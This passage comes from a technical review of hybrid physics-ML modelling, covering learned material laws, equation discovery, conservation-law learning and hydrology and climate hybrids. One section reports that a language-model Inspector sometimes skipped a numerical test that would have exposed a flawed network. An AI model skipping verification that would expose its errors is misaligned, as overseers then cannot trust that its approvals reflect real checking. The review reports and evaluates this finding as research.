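Linka and Kuhl's networks include this energy as a special case. For rubber, the network takes the first and second powers of I₁ − 3 and I₂ − 3 and applies both the identity and the function exp(wx) − 1 to each, where w is a learned weight. This gives eight terms with twelve weights. Several classical laws of rubber consist of one or two of these terms, so a trained network can be a known law with fitted constants.

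They compared this design with ordinary networks on published measurements, including the rubber data that L. R. G. Treloar collected in 1944. Both fitted the data almost perfectly. For one material with only seven data points, the ordinary network, which had 25 parameters, oscillated between the points, while the constitutive network gave a smooth curve. Beyond the largest measured stretch, the stress predicted by the ordinary networks abruptly stopped rising. The constitutive network's prediction continued smoothly, which is more plausible but isn't evidence that it was accurate there.

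The ambiguity in the two-parameter example also appeared with real data. Linka and Kuhl trained the network on Treloar's whole tension curve from six random starting points. It fitted the curve equally well each time, but with different laws. One combined (I₁ − 3)² with I₂ − 3, and another used I₁ − 3 and two exponentials of I₂. When they trained the network on tension, equibiaxial and pure shear data together, every starting point led to the same law.

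Even a unique answer is only the best one within the chosen family of laws. For rubber at 20 °C, the network produced a law with three terms and five constants. Linka and Kuhl describe it as slightly underestimating the equibiaxial stress, but the shortfall isn't always slight. With their published constants, the law gives about 0.60 MPa at a stretch of 1.95 in both directions, where Treloar measured 0.77 MPa.

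The choice of inputs matters more for living tissue. Tacke's group, which had language models write the networks, used measurements of human grey matter, with only 17 points each for tension, compression and shear. The best expert-designed model had R² values of 0.96, 0.99 and 1.00 on the three tests, while the best network from Claude Opus 4.7 that met the physical restrictions had 0.45, 0.88 and 0.98. The expert model took the three stretches as inputs, but the network had to use the invariants. For an isotropic material, either set can be computed from the other, so both contain the same information. But the invariants seem to have made brain tissue's different responses to tension and compression harder to express.

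On pig skin, the network did better than the expert design, with an average R² of 0.90 over ten curves compared with 0.83. Both were least accurate at predicting stress in a direction that was hardly stretched. Tacke and colleagues also used a fictitious rubber whose true law they knew, so they could check the networks on any deformation. After training on tension, equibiaxial and pure shear data, the network stayed accurate for deformations between these tests and somewhat beyond them, which suggests that three well-chosen tests can be enough for a simple isotropic material.

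### Learning without stress measurements

Nobody can measure the stress inside a specimen directly. In a plain strip one can divide the force by the area, but around a hole the stress varies from point to point. Cameras can, however, track how a speckled surface moves. Flaschel, Kumar and De Lorenzis (2020), in *Unsupervised discovery of interpretable hyperelastic constitutive laws*, used the force balance to make up for the missing stresses. Their method, EUCLID, works as follows:

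1. Record the displacement of many points on a specimen, and the total force on each loaded edge.
2. Divide the specimen into small triangles and compute F in each from the displacements.
3. Write the energy as a sum of candidate terms with unknown coefficients θ. The original version had 43 candidates.
4. Compute the net force at each point in terms of θ. It should be zero in the interior, and on each loaded edge the forces should add up to the measured total.
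5. Find the θ that comes closest to meeting these conditions, with a penalty that favours few nonzero coefficients.
6. Reject the result if the energy is negative or fails to rise as the deformation grows. In that case, increase the penalty and try again.
7. Drop the terms with negligible coefficients and refit the rest without the penalty.

The force-balance conditions in the interior can't determine the material's overall stiffness. Doubling every coefficient doubles every force, so the interior stays in balance, and setting every coefficient to zero (θ = 0) balances it exactly. The measured edge forces are needed to determine the overall stiffness.

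A plate with a hole is useful because the material near the hole stretches in many different ways at once, so one test can partly replace separate tension, shear and equibiaxial tests. In simulated experiments with added noise, EUCLID accurately recovered five known laws from such a plate. Without the penalty on the number of terms, the balance conditions weren't enough to identify the right law. The method also assumes that the plate is the same material throughout. If one corner were stiffer, that difference would distort the fitted coefficients, much as the overlooked heater in the rod distorted the fitted conductances.

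Abbasi, Ricci and colleagues (2025) later tested EUCLID on real rubber in *Discovery of Hyperelastic Constitutive Laws from Experimental Data with EUCLID*. They stretched strips, wide sheets and six specimens with different patterns of holes, all cut from natural rubber. They expanded the library to 521 candidate terms and compared EUCLID with the usual practice of choosing a law and fitting its constants. They concluded that EUCLID was more flexible and showed strong potential for modelling real materials. In tension, the rubber stiffened sharply above a stretch of about 2.75, but the pure shear test went only to 1.8, so its data alone couldn't have revealed the stiffening.

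Alheit and colleagues studied this problem with simulated data. They combined EUCLID with a constitutive network to fit constants inside an exponential, which the original method couldn't do. Laws for soft tissue often contain exponential terms because the tissue stiffens quickly as its fibres tighten. From one loading of a plate with a hole, the combined method recovered the true law almost exactly whenever its library contained the right terms.

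When the library lacked a law's terms, accuracy depended on how far the new deformations went beyond the training data. For two tissue laws with exponentials missing from the library, the median errors outside the sampled range were 0.41 and 2.2 times the typical training stress. For two laws without exponentials, they were 0.11 and 0.043 times that stress. Even a law that was recovered almost perfectly had a largest error of 4,400 times the typical stress, because a tiny error in an exponent grows enormously at large strains.

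These figures overstate the errors in practical use, because a real body tends not to deform in ways that require a lot of energy. When Alheit's group simulated stretching a different plate, one with elliptical holes, to twice its height, the median errors for the two difficult tissue laws fell to about 0.04. The largest errors were still 17 and 24 times the typical stress. An engineer could use such a law to estimate the average load, but should be wary of using it to predict where the tissue would tear.

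### Learning from motion

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Neural Constitutive Laws From Motion Observations for Generalizable PDE Dynamics*, extended the hybrid approach to materials that flow or deform permanently. Their system, NCLaw, keeps the equation of motion fixed:

density × acceleration = ∇·P + density × body force,

where the body force per unit mass is usually gravity. One network gives the stress from the elastic part of the deformation. A second network decides how much of the deformation becomes permanent, as when someone dents plasticine. At each time step, the simulator uses the stress to move a cloud of material points, and the second network then updates their elastic deformation. Training compares the simulated positions with the observed ones and works backwards through all the time steps to adjust both networks.

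For each of four simulated materials, Ma's group trained NCLaw on one half-second motion of a cube made of 1,000 points. They then tested it over a period twice as long, with new velocities, on new shapes and on a sloping floor. The table gives the average squared error in position for the new shapes, in units of 0.0001. The graph network learns all the motion from data. The elastic-only network has the same fixed equation as NCLaw but assumes that no deformation is permanent.

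| Material | NCLaw | Graph network | Elastic-only network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jelly | 4.1 | 1,600 | 0.56 |
| Sand | 3.6 | 3,400 | 2,300 |
| Plasticine | 2.3 | 370 | 2,800 |
| Water | 2.4 | 2,900 | 510 |

The elastic-only network was best for jelly, which is elastic, but failed badly on sand and plasticine, which also deform permanently. Fixing more of the physics thus helped only when that physics was right. The graph network was unlikely to do well after training on a single motion, since its developers had used at least 1,000 for similar tasks. The comparison therefore shows that NCLaw needs far less data, but a graph network might still match it if given more. When Ma and colleagues supplied the correct form of the law and fitted only its constants, the average error across all the tests was thousands of times smaller than NCLaw's.

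NCLaw's networks respect rotations and give zero stress in the undeformed state. Without the zero-stress condition, the simulation of plasticine blew up during training. But the network doesn't derive stress from an energy function, and Ma's group left enforcing the second law of thermodynamics to future work. The learned material could therefore create energy over a cycle of deformation, even though the equation of motion is exact.

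They also filmed a piece of real dough falling and hitting the ground, tracking green dots on its surface. The trained model reproduced the fall, and they then used it to predict how a star-shaped piece of the same dough would deform. They report a good match but support it mainly with pictures, and the video showed the motion in only two dimensions. This test is much weaker than the simulated ones, where they knew the position of every point.

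### Doing without a constitutive relation

In 2016, Trenton Kirchdoerfer and Michael Ortiz proposed keeping the balance equations and dropping the material law. As Flaschel and colleagues describe the method, the solver assigns each point of the body a strain and a stress that satisfy the balance equations and lie as close as possible to an entry in a table of measured strains and stresses.

For example, suppose a known load on a strip fixes the stress at 1.2 MPa. Treloar's tension data contain stresses of 1.06 and 1.24 MPa, at stretches of 3.62 and 4.06. The solver picks the closer stress, 1.24 MPa, and returns a stretch of 4.06. Linear interpolation between the two points would give about 3.96. More measurements would shrink the jumps between entries, but for any stress above the largest measured one, the solver would return the last stretch in the table, 7.69.

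This design avoids the error of choosing the wrong family of functions, such as an isotropic law for skin. Researchers have extended it to moving bodies, permanent deformation and fracture. Its main weakness is that it needs a lot of data. A table of tension tests contains nothing close to an equibiaxial stretch, and complete stress measurements are available only for simple tests. A later version recovers the stresses from displacements and loads, much as EUCLID does, but without assuming a formula.

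Flaschel's group object that a method with no material law can't give insight into the material. The objection is fair if the aim is to understand rubber, but less so if the aim is to predict how a particular part will deform. The method also has an advantage when data are missing, because a large distance between the nearest entry and the state that the solver assigns shows that the prediction has little support. The two-parameter law gives 1.97 or 15.75 MPa in the equibiaxial test with no such warning.

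## Searching for the structure as well as the relation

In every hybrid so far, a person chose the variables and decided how they connect, and the program learned the one remaining relation. Those choices are easy for a rod or a rubber sheet, but they may take most of the effort for a poorly understood system. A mistake in the structure also becomes a mistake in the learned law, as happened with the overlooked heater in the rod. Behandish and colleagues built a program called CyPhy (short for "cyber-physicist") that searches for the structure as well.

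### How CyPhy searches

The user first specifies the space and time that the data come from. For a pendulum that is time alone, and for the surface of a metal plate it is two dimensions of space plus time. The user also gives the units and type of each measured variable, such as a value at an instant or a flow through a surface over an interval. Each hypothesis is an interaction network, which is a Tonti diagram with looser rules about which variables a constitutive relation can connect. The search goes like this:

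1. Start from a network that contains only the measured variables and any known sources or boundary conditions.
2. Extend it by a small step: take differences of an existing variable, add a latent variable (one that nobody measured), or link two variables by an unknown function.
3. Check whether the new link closes a cycle. If it does, two routes through the network lead to the same variable, and requiring them to agree gives an equation.
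4. Fit the unknown functions so that the two routes disagree as little as possible on the data.
5. Score the hypothesis by the remaining error plus a penalty for each departure from the usual pattern of Tonti diagrams. The user sets the weights.
6. Go back to step 2 with the most promising network.

Step 3 separates definitions from claims. If the program only defines a new variable T as some function of a pendulum's angle, no measurement can contradict it. Data can contradict the program once it has a second way to compute T, because the two values may disagree.

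The program uses A* search, a standard method for finding the shortest path through a large set of options, to choose which network to extend next. An unfinished network has no measured error yet, so the program can discard it only when its penalty alone is too high for it to be the best. The program therefore tries simple structures that resemble known physics first.

### The pendulum

For a pendulum, the only input was a record of the angle θ over time. Taking differences gives the angular velocity ω. With at most one further chain of latent variables, there are 16 possible structures, some of them too incomplete to test. In one of them, the program adds the latent variables L = f₂(ω) and T = f₁(θ) and requires T to be the rate of change of L:

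f₁(θ) = d/dt f₂(ω).

Each function could combine a constant, x, x², sin x and cos x. The best fit was f₁(θ) = c₁ sin θ and f₂(ω) = c₂ω. A physicist would recognise L as angular momentum and T as torque, but the program worked without names for them.

A pendulum of length r obeys d²θ/dt² = −(g/r) sin θ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Substituting this into the fitted equation gives

c₁ sin θ = c₂ d²θ/dt² = −c₂(g/r) sin θ,

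so c₁/c₂ = −g/r. The paper prints this ratio upside down, but its fitted equation, sin θ = −0.1005 d²θ/dt², agrees with the derivation and gives g/r ≈ 9.95. The data determine only the ratio because a heavier bob of the same length swings in the same way.

A different structure had the lowest test error:

1 = −0.907 cos θ + 0.0462 ω².

The fitted equation expresses conservation of energy. A pendulum's energy, divided by its mass and the square of its length, is E = ω²/2 − (g/r) cos θ. Dividing both sides by E gives the fitted form, and the two coefficients then imply E ≈ 10.8 and g/r ≈ 9.81. Behandish's group hadn't expected this result, because the structure doesn't correspond to any Tonti diagram. The energy equation had a test error of 0.0008, against 0.51 for the torque equation. The group attributes the torque equation's larger error to taking differences of the data twice.

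The torque equation is nevertheless the more general of the two. The coefficients of the energy equation depend on E, which is specific to one motion. If the same pendulum starts from rest at 60 degrees, E is about −4.9 and the correct coefficients are 2 for cos θ and −0.102 for ω². At the start of that motion, the right side of the fitted equation would equal −0.45 instead of 1. The torque equation holds unchanged for both motions. The energy equation could fit the test data so closely only if they had the same energy as the training data, so the test can't have revealed this difference.

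The torque equation has a lower penalty for unusual structure than the energy equation (1.6 versus 2.1), which partly offsets its larger error. With equal weights on penalty and error, the totals would be 2.11 for the torque equation and 2.10 for the energy equation, so which one ranks first depends on the weights the user chooses.

### Ultrasound in metal

CyPhy found the wave equation in ultrasound measurements of metal samples, a harder problem with data from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Wide neighbourhoods worked better than local relations. They came from an integral form, which balances totals over a whole region instead of taking differences between neighbouring cells.

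Noise explains much of the advantage. A second difference has the form (a − 2b + c)/h², where a, b and c are neighboring readings and h is the grid spacing. If each reading has an independent error of typical size σ, the result has an error of about 2.4σ/h², so halving the spacing quadruples the error. In the integral form, the flows between cells inside a region cancel, and the program can smooth the readings with a polynomial before adding them up.

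The paper compares CyPhy's hypotheses only with one another. It reports no purely statistical baseline for either problem and no out-of-distribution test. The experiments show that such a search can recover known equations, but they don't test the group's claim that statistical methods fall short.

### Other ways to find an equation

The most widely used alternative is sparse regression over a list of candidate terms. For the pendulum, a SINDy user might list 1, θ, ω, θ², sin θ and cos θ. The program estimates the rate of change of ω from the data, fits it as a weighted sum of the listed terms, and removes terms with small weights. Ideally only −(g/r) sin θ remains. PDE-FIND adds derivatives in space to the list, so it can also find equations for heat or waves. EUCLID, which recovered the energy of rubber from a stretched plate, works the same way. CyPhy used PDE-FIND's regression to fit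 some of its coefficients, but its own search determined which equation to fit.

These methods can't find the right equation if one of its terms is missing from the list, as Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-driven discovery of governing differential equations across physical systems*. Without sin θ, the regression might return something like θ − θ³/6. At 60 degrees this is only about 1% too low, but with the pendulum upside down, where the true value is zero, it gives −2.0, which means an acceleration of twice the pendulum's true maximum. A longer list helps but can't guarantee that it's complete. Even with a complete list, different equations can produce motions that nobody could tell apart over a limited time. Lou and colleagues also warn that what looks like noise may come from a term missing from the model.

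AI Feynman searches for a formula that gives one measured quantity in terms of others. It first looks for properties that narrow the search. For example, suppose the period of a pendulum's small swings could depend on the pendulum's length r, its mass and the gravitational acceleration g. The only combination of these with units of time is √(r/g), up to a constant factor, so the mass drops out and only that constant remains to fit. For harder formulas, the program trains a neural network on the data and uses it to test whether the formula has symmetries or splits into parts with fewer inputs. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a 2026 survey, says these steps greatly reduce the number of formulas to search. However, AI Feynman was a method for algebraic formulas, and finding an equation of motion also requires a way to estimate and represent derivatives.

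*Discovering Interpretable Physical Models using Symbolic Regression and Discrete Exterior Calculus* (Manti and Lucantonio, 2023) describes the method most similar to CyPhy. It also starts from Tonti's work and assigns each variable to points, lines or surfaces, so the program never adds a temperature at a point to a flow through a surface. Manti and Lucantonio assume that the system settles where its energy is lowest, and the program searches for a formula that gives this energy. It generates 2,000 random formulas, solves for the lowest-energy state of each one, and compares that state with the data. It then mutates and recombines the better formulas and repeats the process.

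Manti and Lucantonio first tested the Poisson equation, which describes, among other things, steady heat flow in a plate with a fixed conductivity. The search found the correct energy in 66% of 50 runs. Without a penalty on formula length, the rate fell to 60% and the formulas averaged 40 symbols, although nine were enough. When they used the best of these long formulas as the starting population and restored the penalty, all 50 runs found the correct energy.

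The second test imitated an experiment on a bent rod, with about 5% noise and an unknown stiffness. The top-ranked formula was correct except for a constant factor, but it gave a stiffness of 37.0 instead of the true 7.85. Every mesh segment had length 0.1, and the program had absorbed this length into the stiffness. Multiplying by twice the segment length gives 7.41, the best estimate possible from the noisy data. Two other formulas had lower test errors than the correct one, but they contained the sine of a sine, which does not appear in the theory.

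Something similar happened with a stretched elastic sheet, where the reported success rate was 92%. In three of the four best formulas, the energy per unit area depended on the size of the whole sheet. These formulas equal the true energy for the training examples, which were all uniformly deformed squares of area 1, but they would be wrong for a larger sheet. Manti and Lucantonio found the problem and showed how to correct it by working through the algebra, which they could do only because the results were formulas.

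| Method | What the user supplies | What the program finds |
|---|---|---|
| CyPhy | Space and time, types of the measured variables, a family of functions | Latent variables, links and constants |
| SINDy and PDE-FIND | State variables and a list of candidate terms | The terms that appear and their coefficients |
| AI Feynman | Input and output quantities with their units | A formula connecting them |
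| Manti and Lucantonio | A mesh, typed variables, loads, and the assumption of lowest energy | A formula for the energy |

### Learning what is conserved

CyPhy assumes its conservation laws. Some researchers instead search recordings of a moving system for quantities that stay constant. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recounts how Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson recovered conservation relations from motion data this way in 2009.

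Liu and Tegmark (2020), in *AI Poincaré*, count the conserved quantities before looking for formulas. The state of a weight on a spring is two numbers, its position and velocity. A long recording traces a closed curve in the plane of these numbers, whereas it could spread over the whole plane if nothing were conserved. The plane has two dimensions and the curve has one, so there is 2 − 1 = 1 conserved quantity, the energy. To measure the dimension in more complicated systems, the program moves a recorded state by a random amount, and a trained network pulls it back to the set of recorded states. The network cancels movements that would change a conserved quantity and keeps the others.

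Liu and Tegmark's program counted the conserved quantities correctly for all five systems they tried, from the spring to three bodies under gravity. AI Feynman then found formulas for 10 of the 13 quantities. However, the count describes only the recorded motion, which may not be typical of the system. A double pendulum has four state variables and in general conserves only its energy. When Liu and Tegmark released it with both arms at about 65 degrees, it kept repeating the same motion, and the program counted three conserved quantities.

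There is also no unique formula to find, because any function of conserved quantities is itself conserved, as Arora, Bihlo and colleagues (2023) note in *Model-agnostic machine learning of conservation laws from data*. Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026) show in *Prediction Is Not Physics* that this can be a serious problem. They trained a network to produce a number that stayed constant along each recording but differed between recordings. The R² between this number and the energy was below 0.001 for a pendulum and a spring, and 0.71 for a projectile.

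Part of the explanation may be that a function of energy can stay constant along each motion yet correlate poorly with energy, because it rises and then falls as energy increases. The training objective was also weak, because it compared only neighbouring readings, 0.005 seconds apart, and squared the difference. A quantity that drifted steadily by 1 over the 199 steps of a recording would add only (1/199)², or about 0.000025, to the training error. Training therefore did little to penalize quantities that weren't conserved.

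When Bukowski and colleagues added a small term that matched the learned number to the true energy at the start of each recording, R² rose to at least 0.996 on all three systems. This works only if someone already knows the energy. They also used learned energies as a soft constraint on a network that generates motions step by step. The energy of the generated pendulum still varied by about 0.02 within a run, compared with less than a millionth in the simulated data.

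A hard constraint is possible even when the conserved quantity is unknown. Arora and colleagues write the equations of motion as

dx/dt = S(x)∇I(x),

where x is the state, I is a learned function, and S is a learned matrix that changes sign when one exchanges its rows and columns. For any such matrix, ∇I·S∇I = 0, so I stays constant whatever the network has learned. For the pendulum, x = (θ, ω), the rows of S are (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and I = ω²/2 − (g/r) cos θ. Multiplying out gives dθ/dt = ω and dω/dt = −(g/r) sin θ, which is the correct law. Fitting I and S to a recording therefore yields the conserved quantity and the equations of motion together.

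The form assumes that something is conserved. If friction brings every swing of a pendulum to rest at the bottom, a continuous function that stays constant along each swing must have the same value for all of them, so it carries no information. Forcing the model to conserve something would then distort the law it learns.

Training a network to predict motion can also lead it to conserved quantities, without a separate training term for constancy. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Networks* (2026), an encoder turns a state and its time into a few numbers, which must stay constant along each stretch of motion for prediction to be perfect. For a typical trajectory, the learned numbers came within 2–12% of conserved quantities, relative to the size of the motion. The researchers still had to compare these numbers with the energy and the starting phase to find out what they represented.

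### Language models as designers

All these searches depend on someone choosing the variables, terms or operations. Since 2024, researchers have tried using language models to make more of these choices. Tacke and colleagues trace the idea to the Scientific Generative Agent, in which a language model proposed formulas for a material and a simulator fitted the constants. A later version for elastic materials was more accurate than the original but less accurate than networks designed by experts. In the next system, GenCANN, the language model wrote the code for a complete constitutive network. Its networks were as accurate as the experts', but nothing checked whether they obeyed the physical restrictions on a stress law.

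A network with the right design meets those restrictions automatically, but only if the code implements the design correctly. Tacke and colleagues therefore divided the work between two agents. The Creator receives the data and a list of nine physical constraints and writes the network's code. After automatic tests check that the code runs, the Inspector reads it and judges, with reasons, whether it meets each constraint. If the Inspector objects to anything, the Creator must revise the network. Once the Inspector approves, the Creator sees how well the network fits and tries twice to improve it. Each run produces three approved networks, and the pipeline keeps the most accurate.

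Tacke's group tested numerically whether the approved networks were admissible. Besides running the closed-loop test for created energy, for example, they rotated many deformed states and checked that the energy stayed the same. A network that fails such a test breaks a constraint, but one that passes may still break it in states that weren't sampled.

They ran the pipeline ten times on each of four datasets. The table gives the share of approved networks that passed every test. Without an Inspector, every network that ran counted as approved.

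| Language model | Creator alone | With Inspector | Inspector with access to the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 95% | 93% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47% | 60% | 83% |

Tacke's group conclude that two agents are better than one, but the evidence for this is weak with Opus. Each percentage comes from about 120 networks, so the rise from 90% to 95% is a difference of about six networks, which could easily be chance. The Inspector also didn't reliably tell good networks from bad ones. Of the networks it rejected that the group then tested, 97% were admissible, slightly more than among those it approved. Its objections may still have helped by prompting useful revisions.

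The improvement is clearer for Kimi, especially once the Inspector could run the numerical tests. Kimi tended to run either all of them or none, while Opus usually ran one or two, as instructed, and sometimes skipped a test that would have exposed an error. The group let the Inspector choose which tests to run because they wanted to measure the language models' own judgement. Someone who only wants a sound material law should run every test on every network, which doesn't require a second agent. Cost is hardly a consideration, since a complete run cost less than a dollar in every configuration.

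The language model also had limited freedom as a designer. The instructions fixed the invariants as inputs and assumed an elastic material that keeps its volume. Within those limits, the Creator chose the network's layers and building blocks and, for skin, also how to learn the direction of the fibres.

In *Engineering-Oriented Symbolic Regression*, Wu, Su and colleagues (2026) instead used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, to write restrictions on the formula and a conventional search to find it. Given the description "isotropic hyperelasticity", the model chose the invariants as inputs, excluded sines and cosines because rubber doesn't soften and stiffen periodically, and wrote a test of whether the energy is convex in the invariants. It also helped choose among the best candidates after the search.

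Using Treloar's tension and equibiaxial data, the system found

ψ = 0.116(I₁ − 3) + 0.031(I₂ − 3) + (I₁ − 3) / (77.9 − 1.05(I₁ − 3)).

The first two terms are the simple two-constant energy for rubber. The third term grows without limit as the stretch in tension approaches 8.8, much as real rubber stiffens when its polymer chains are almost straight. The search also found a formula with a slightly lower fitting error, 0.006 against 0.008, but it consisted of nested roots and exponentials and failed the convexity test.

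The chosen formula predicted the pure shear data well, although the search had not used them. Pure shear lies between tension and equibiaxial stretching, so this is a fairly easy test. The limit at 8.8 is less certain, because Treloar's tension data stop at a stretch of 7.69. Wu and colleagues also simulated a notched strip pulled to three times its length, and the formula gave a stable solution. A widely used six-constant law fitted the curves more closely, but it made the solver fail where the clamps squeezed the rubber to 16% of its thickness. The failure shows why a close fit isn't enough for engineering use, though one simulation with one set of fitted constants doesn't discredit that law.

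Rubber is among the most thoroughly studied elastic materials, and Gemini's training probably included both Treloar's data and laws with a limiting stretch. Its success here is therefore little evidence of how it would do on a material that nobody has described. A better example of discovery may be EqGPT, a generative model that builds equations from mathematical symbols. According to Lou and colleagues, it used experimental data to find a previously unreported equation for steep water waves close to breaking.

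## When built-in structure improves generalisation and when it does harm

Most of the hybrids described so far learned from simulations that obeyed the same balance as the hybrid, so the built-in part was bound to be true of the data. Measurements from rain gauges and weather stations may not obey that balance, because the instruments miss some of the water and heat. Rudolph, Kurz and Rakitsch (2024) write in *Hybrid Modeling Design Patterns* that predictions from first principles carry over to new conditions "as long as the underlying assumptions of the model still hold". Even when a law holds for a river, it can fail for the measurements the model learns from.

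### A network that keeps account of water

Hydrologists predict a river's daily flow from the weather over its basin, the land that drains into it. One of their most accurate tools is the LSTM (long short-term memory), a neural network that carries numbers called cell states from one day to the next. An ordinary LSTM can predict that a river carries away more water than ever fell on its basin.

Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues (2021), in *MC-LSTM*, turned the cell states into amounts of water. Their mass-conserving LSTM does three things each day:

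1. It moves water between cells. The shares that leave a cell, together with the share that stays, add up to 1.
2. It divides the day's rain among the cells, again in shares that add up to 1.
3. It releases a fraction of each cell's water and keeps the rest.

The network learns the shares and fractions, which can depend on temperature, sunshine and the type of basin. Suppose two cells hold 6.2 and 3.8 millimetres after step 1, and 10 millimetres of rain falls. If the rain splits 7 to 3, the cells hold 13.2 and 6.8. If half of the first cell and a tenth of the second then drain away, the river gets 6.6 + 0.68 = 7.28 millimetres and the cells keep 12.72. These two amounts add up to the original 10 millimetres plus the 10 of rain, as they would for any shares and fractions.

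Adding up a list of numbers is the same kind of bookkeeping, and Hoedt's group used it as a test in which the constraint holds exactly. The network reads a list in which some numbers are marked and must return the sum of the marked ones. The table gives the mean squared error.

| Test | MC-LSTM | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| As in training: 2 marked numbers out of 100, each up to 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 2 marked numbers out of 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.727 |
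| Numbers up to 5 | 0.8 | 21.4 |
| 20 marked numbers | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| 10 marked numbers out of 500, each up to 2.5 | 4.0 | 54.6 |

The built-in balance made little difference on lists like those in training, but a very large difference on lists that were longer or had bigger numbers.

The result was different for rivers. Hoedt and colleagues trained both networks on ten years of data from 447 basins in the United States and scored them by Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), an R² for river flow. The median was 0.744 for the MC-LSTM and 0.763 for the ordinary LSTM. The best of ten conventional models calibrated by specialists scored 0.676. The MC-LSTM did slightly better on the highest 2% of flows, which it underestimated by 14.7%, against 15.7% for the LSTM, but the LSTM did better in later tests on extreme floods.

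### When the rainfall record is wrong

The hydrologist Keith Beven suggested in 2020 why building a water balance into a model might not help. If the gauges record too much or too little rain, the recorded water doesn't balance, and a model that has to conserve water must shift the error to another part of the balance. A network without this constraint can learn to correct for the error. This might explain why networks beat conventional models, nearly all of which conserve water.

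In *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process* (2023), Frame, Kratzert and colleagues tested the idea on 530 American basins with two rainfall records, Daymet and NLDAS. Daymet shows more rain than NLDAS in the eastern United States, probably too much. They trained an LSTM and an MC-LSTM on each record and calibrated the conventional Sacramento model separately for every basin. The table gives the median NSE over ten years they kept out of training.

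| Rainfall record | LSTM | MC-LSTM | Sacramento model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daymet | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| NLDAS | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

Beven was right that requiring a model to conserve mass reduces its accuracy when the rainfall data are biased. On a related metric, the LSTM beat the mass-conserving MC-LSTM in 323 basins with the biased Daymet data, while the MC-LSTM won in 282 basins with NLDAS. Both networks still did better with Daymet than with NLDAS, so Daymet contained more useful information despite its bias, and only the Sacramento model failed to use it.

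Frame and colleagues conclude that the water balance explains only a small part of the gap between networks and conventional models. Median NSE clearly supports this, since with Daymet the balance accounts for about 0.01 of a gap of 0.12. But the balance accounts for about two fifths of the gap in their other measure, mutual information, which is how much a prediction reveals about the observed flow. With all the basins pooled, mutual information was 0.40 for the LSTM, 0.37 for the MC-LSTM and 0.33 for the Sacramento model.

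The MC-LSTM can also compensate for some errors in the data. Some of its cells never drain into the river, so that they can collect the water that evaporates or seeps away. If the record shows 110 millimetres of rain where 100 fell, the network can send the extra 10 to those cells. If the record shows too little rain, the network can only send less water to them. This is not enough once the river carries more than the recorded rain plus the water stored in the basin, as might happen after a storm that the gauges missed or where a spring brings in water from outside the basin. Daymet's error is in the direction that this design tolerates, so the experiment was a fairly mild test of a false balance.

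Frame's group suggest that conservation laws may not be a good foundation for hydrological theory at the scale of a basin. The scores are not enough to support this, because a network with an exact balance and an outlet for losses came within 0.01 of the best model. The group also point out that the balance is essential in climate models. A model that lost a little water in every basin would eventually dry out its simulated planet, however good its daily forecasts were.

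### A learned part that goes around the structure

The MC-LSTM fixes very little, because the network learns what each cell is for. Many hybrid models in hydrology fix more. They use a conventional model with named stores, such as soil water and groundwater, but an LSTM sets its parameters anew each day. In *When physics gets in the way*, Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026) asked whether the stores still constrain anything when the parameters can change daily.

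They began with artificial rivers, for which they knew the true model. When they gave the LSTM the true structure, it kept the three parameters almost constant at their correct values of 0.8, 1.2 and 24. When they gave it a wrong structure, it fitted the river just as well, but only by constantly changing the parameters, for example by making a store drain faster during floods. Because they couldn't distinguish a right structure from a wrong one by accuracy alone, they also used entropy to measure how much the LSTM's internal numbers vary. The LSTM should have to do more when the structure helps less.

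They then used three structures with measurements from 671 basins in Great Britain. The first, SHM, was a plausible model of the kind hydrologists use. The second was a single bucket. The third, which they named Nonsense, sends rain straight into the deep groundwater and then up through the soil to the river.

All three hybrids predicted far better than the same models with constant parameters, but none beat the standalone LSTM. The hybrid with the bucket came closest. The standalone LSTM also had the lowest entropy in 91% of the 671 basins, while the plausible model had the lowest in only 8. Among the hybrids, Nonsense had the lowest median entropy.

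The group traced how this happened in one basin. The Nonsense model has a soil store that overflows when it is full. The LSTM kept adjusting the store's capacity to match its contents, so the store was always full and any new water ran straight through. The LSTM bypassed the groundwater store in a similar way, which left something close to a single bucket with a delay. In the plausible model, too, the LSTM hardly used the groundwater store. The water balance still held in each store, but the stores' names no longer described what they did.

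Low entropy can therefore mean either that a structure is right or that it is easy to bypass, as the group acknowledges, and only the parameters can show which. The comparison across all 671 basins is also less strict than the one with artificial rivers, because the models weren't equally accurate. Still, the result explains why this kind of hybrid differs from one like MEEC-Net, which must use the same fixed flux law for every connection. A parameter that can change daily is hardly a material property, and a structure made of such parameters rules out very little.

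Letting only one of the plausible model's eight parameters vary improved accuracy slightly over the constant version, but accuracy stayed well below that of the full hybrid. Entropy was higher than in the full hybrid, presumably because the LSTM could correct errors across the whole model only by adjusting that one parameter.

### NeuralGCM: fixed winds and learned clouds

Weather and climate models solve equations for the motion and heat of the air on a grid. For anything too small for the grid, such as clouds, modellers write approximate rules and tune them by hand. NeuralGCM (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023, *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*) keeps the solver and replaces the rules with a neural network.

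The fixed solver computes how large-scale winds carry air, heat and moisture around a rotating planet. The same network handles every vertical column of air on Earth, one column at a time. It receives the column's winds, temperature and moisture, how these change horizontally, the incoming sunlight, and the temperature and ice cover of the sea below. It returns the rates of change that clouds, radiation, rain and small-scale motion cause in that column.

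Google's researchers trained the network while it ran inside the solver. They started from past weather in ERA5, a reconstruction of the atmosphere from observations, ran the whole model forward, and adjusted the network to reduce the forecast error. They lengthened the forecasts from 6 hours to as long as 5 days during training. Earlier hybrids used small-scale rules that had been learned separately and inserted afterwards, and many became unstable or drifted.

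NeuralGCM enforces conservation less strictly than the models with learned fluxes. Its network predicts a rate of change for a column rather than the amount that moves from one place to another, so one column can gain something without a matching loss elsewhere. Kochkov's group lists physical constraints among the problems still to solve. In later tests, other groups held the average surface pressure, which reflects the total mass of air, constant to keep the simulations stable.

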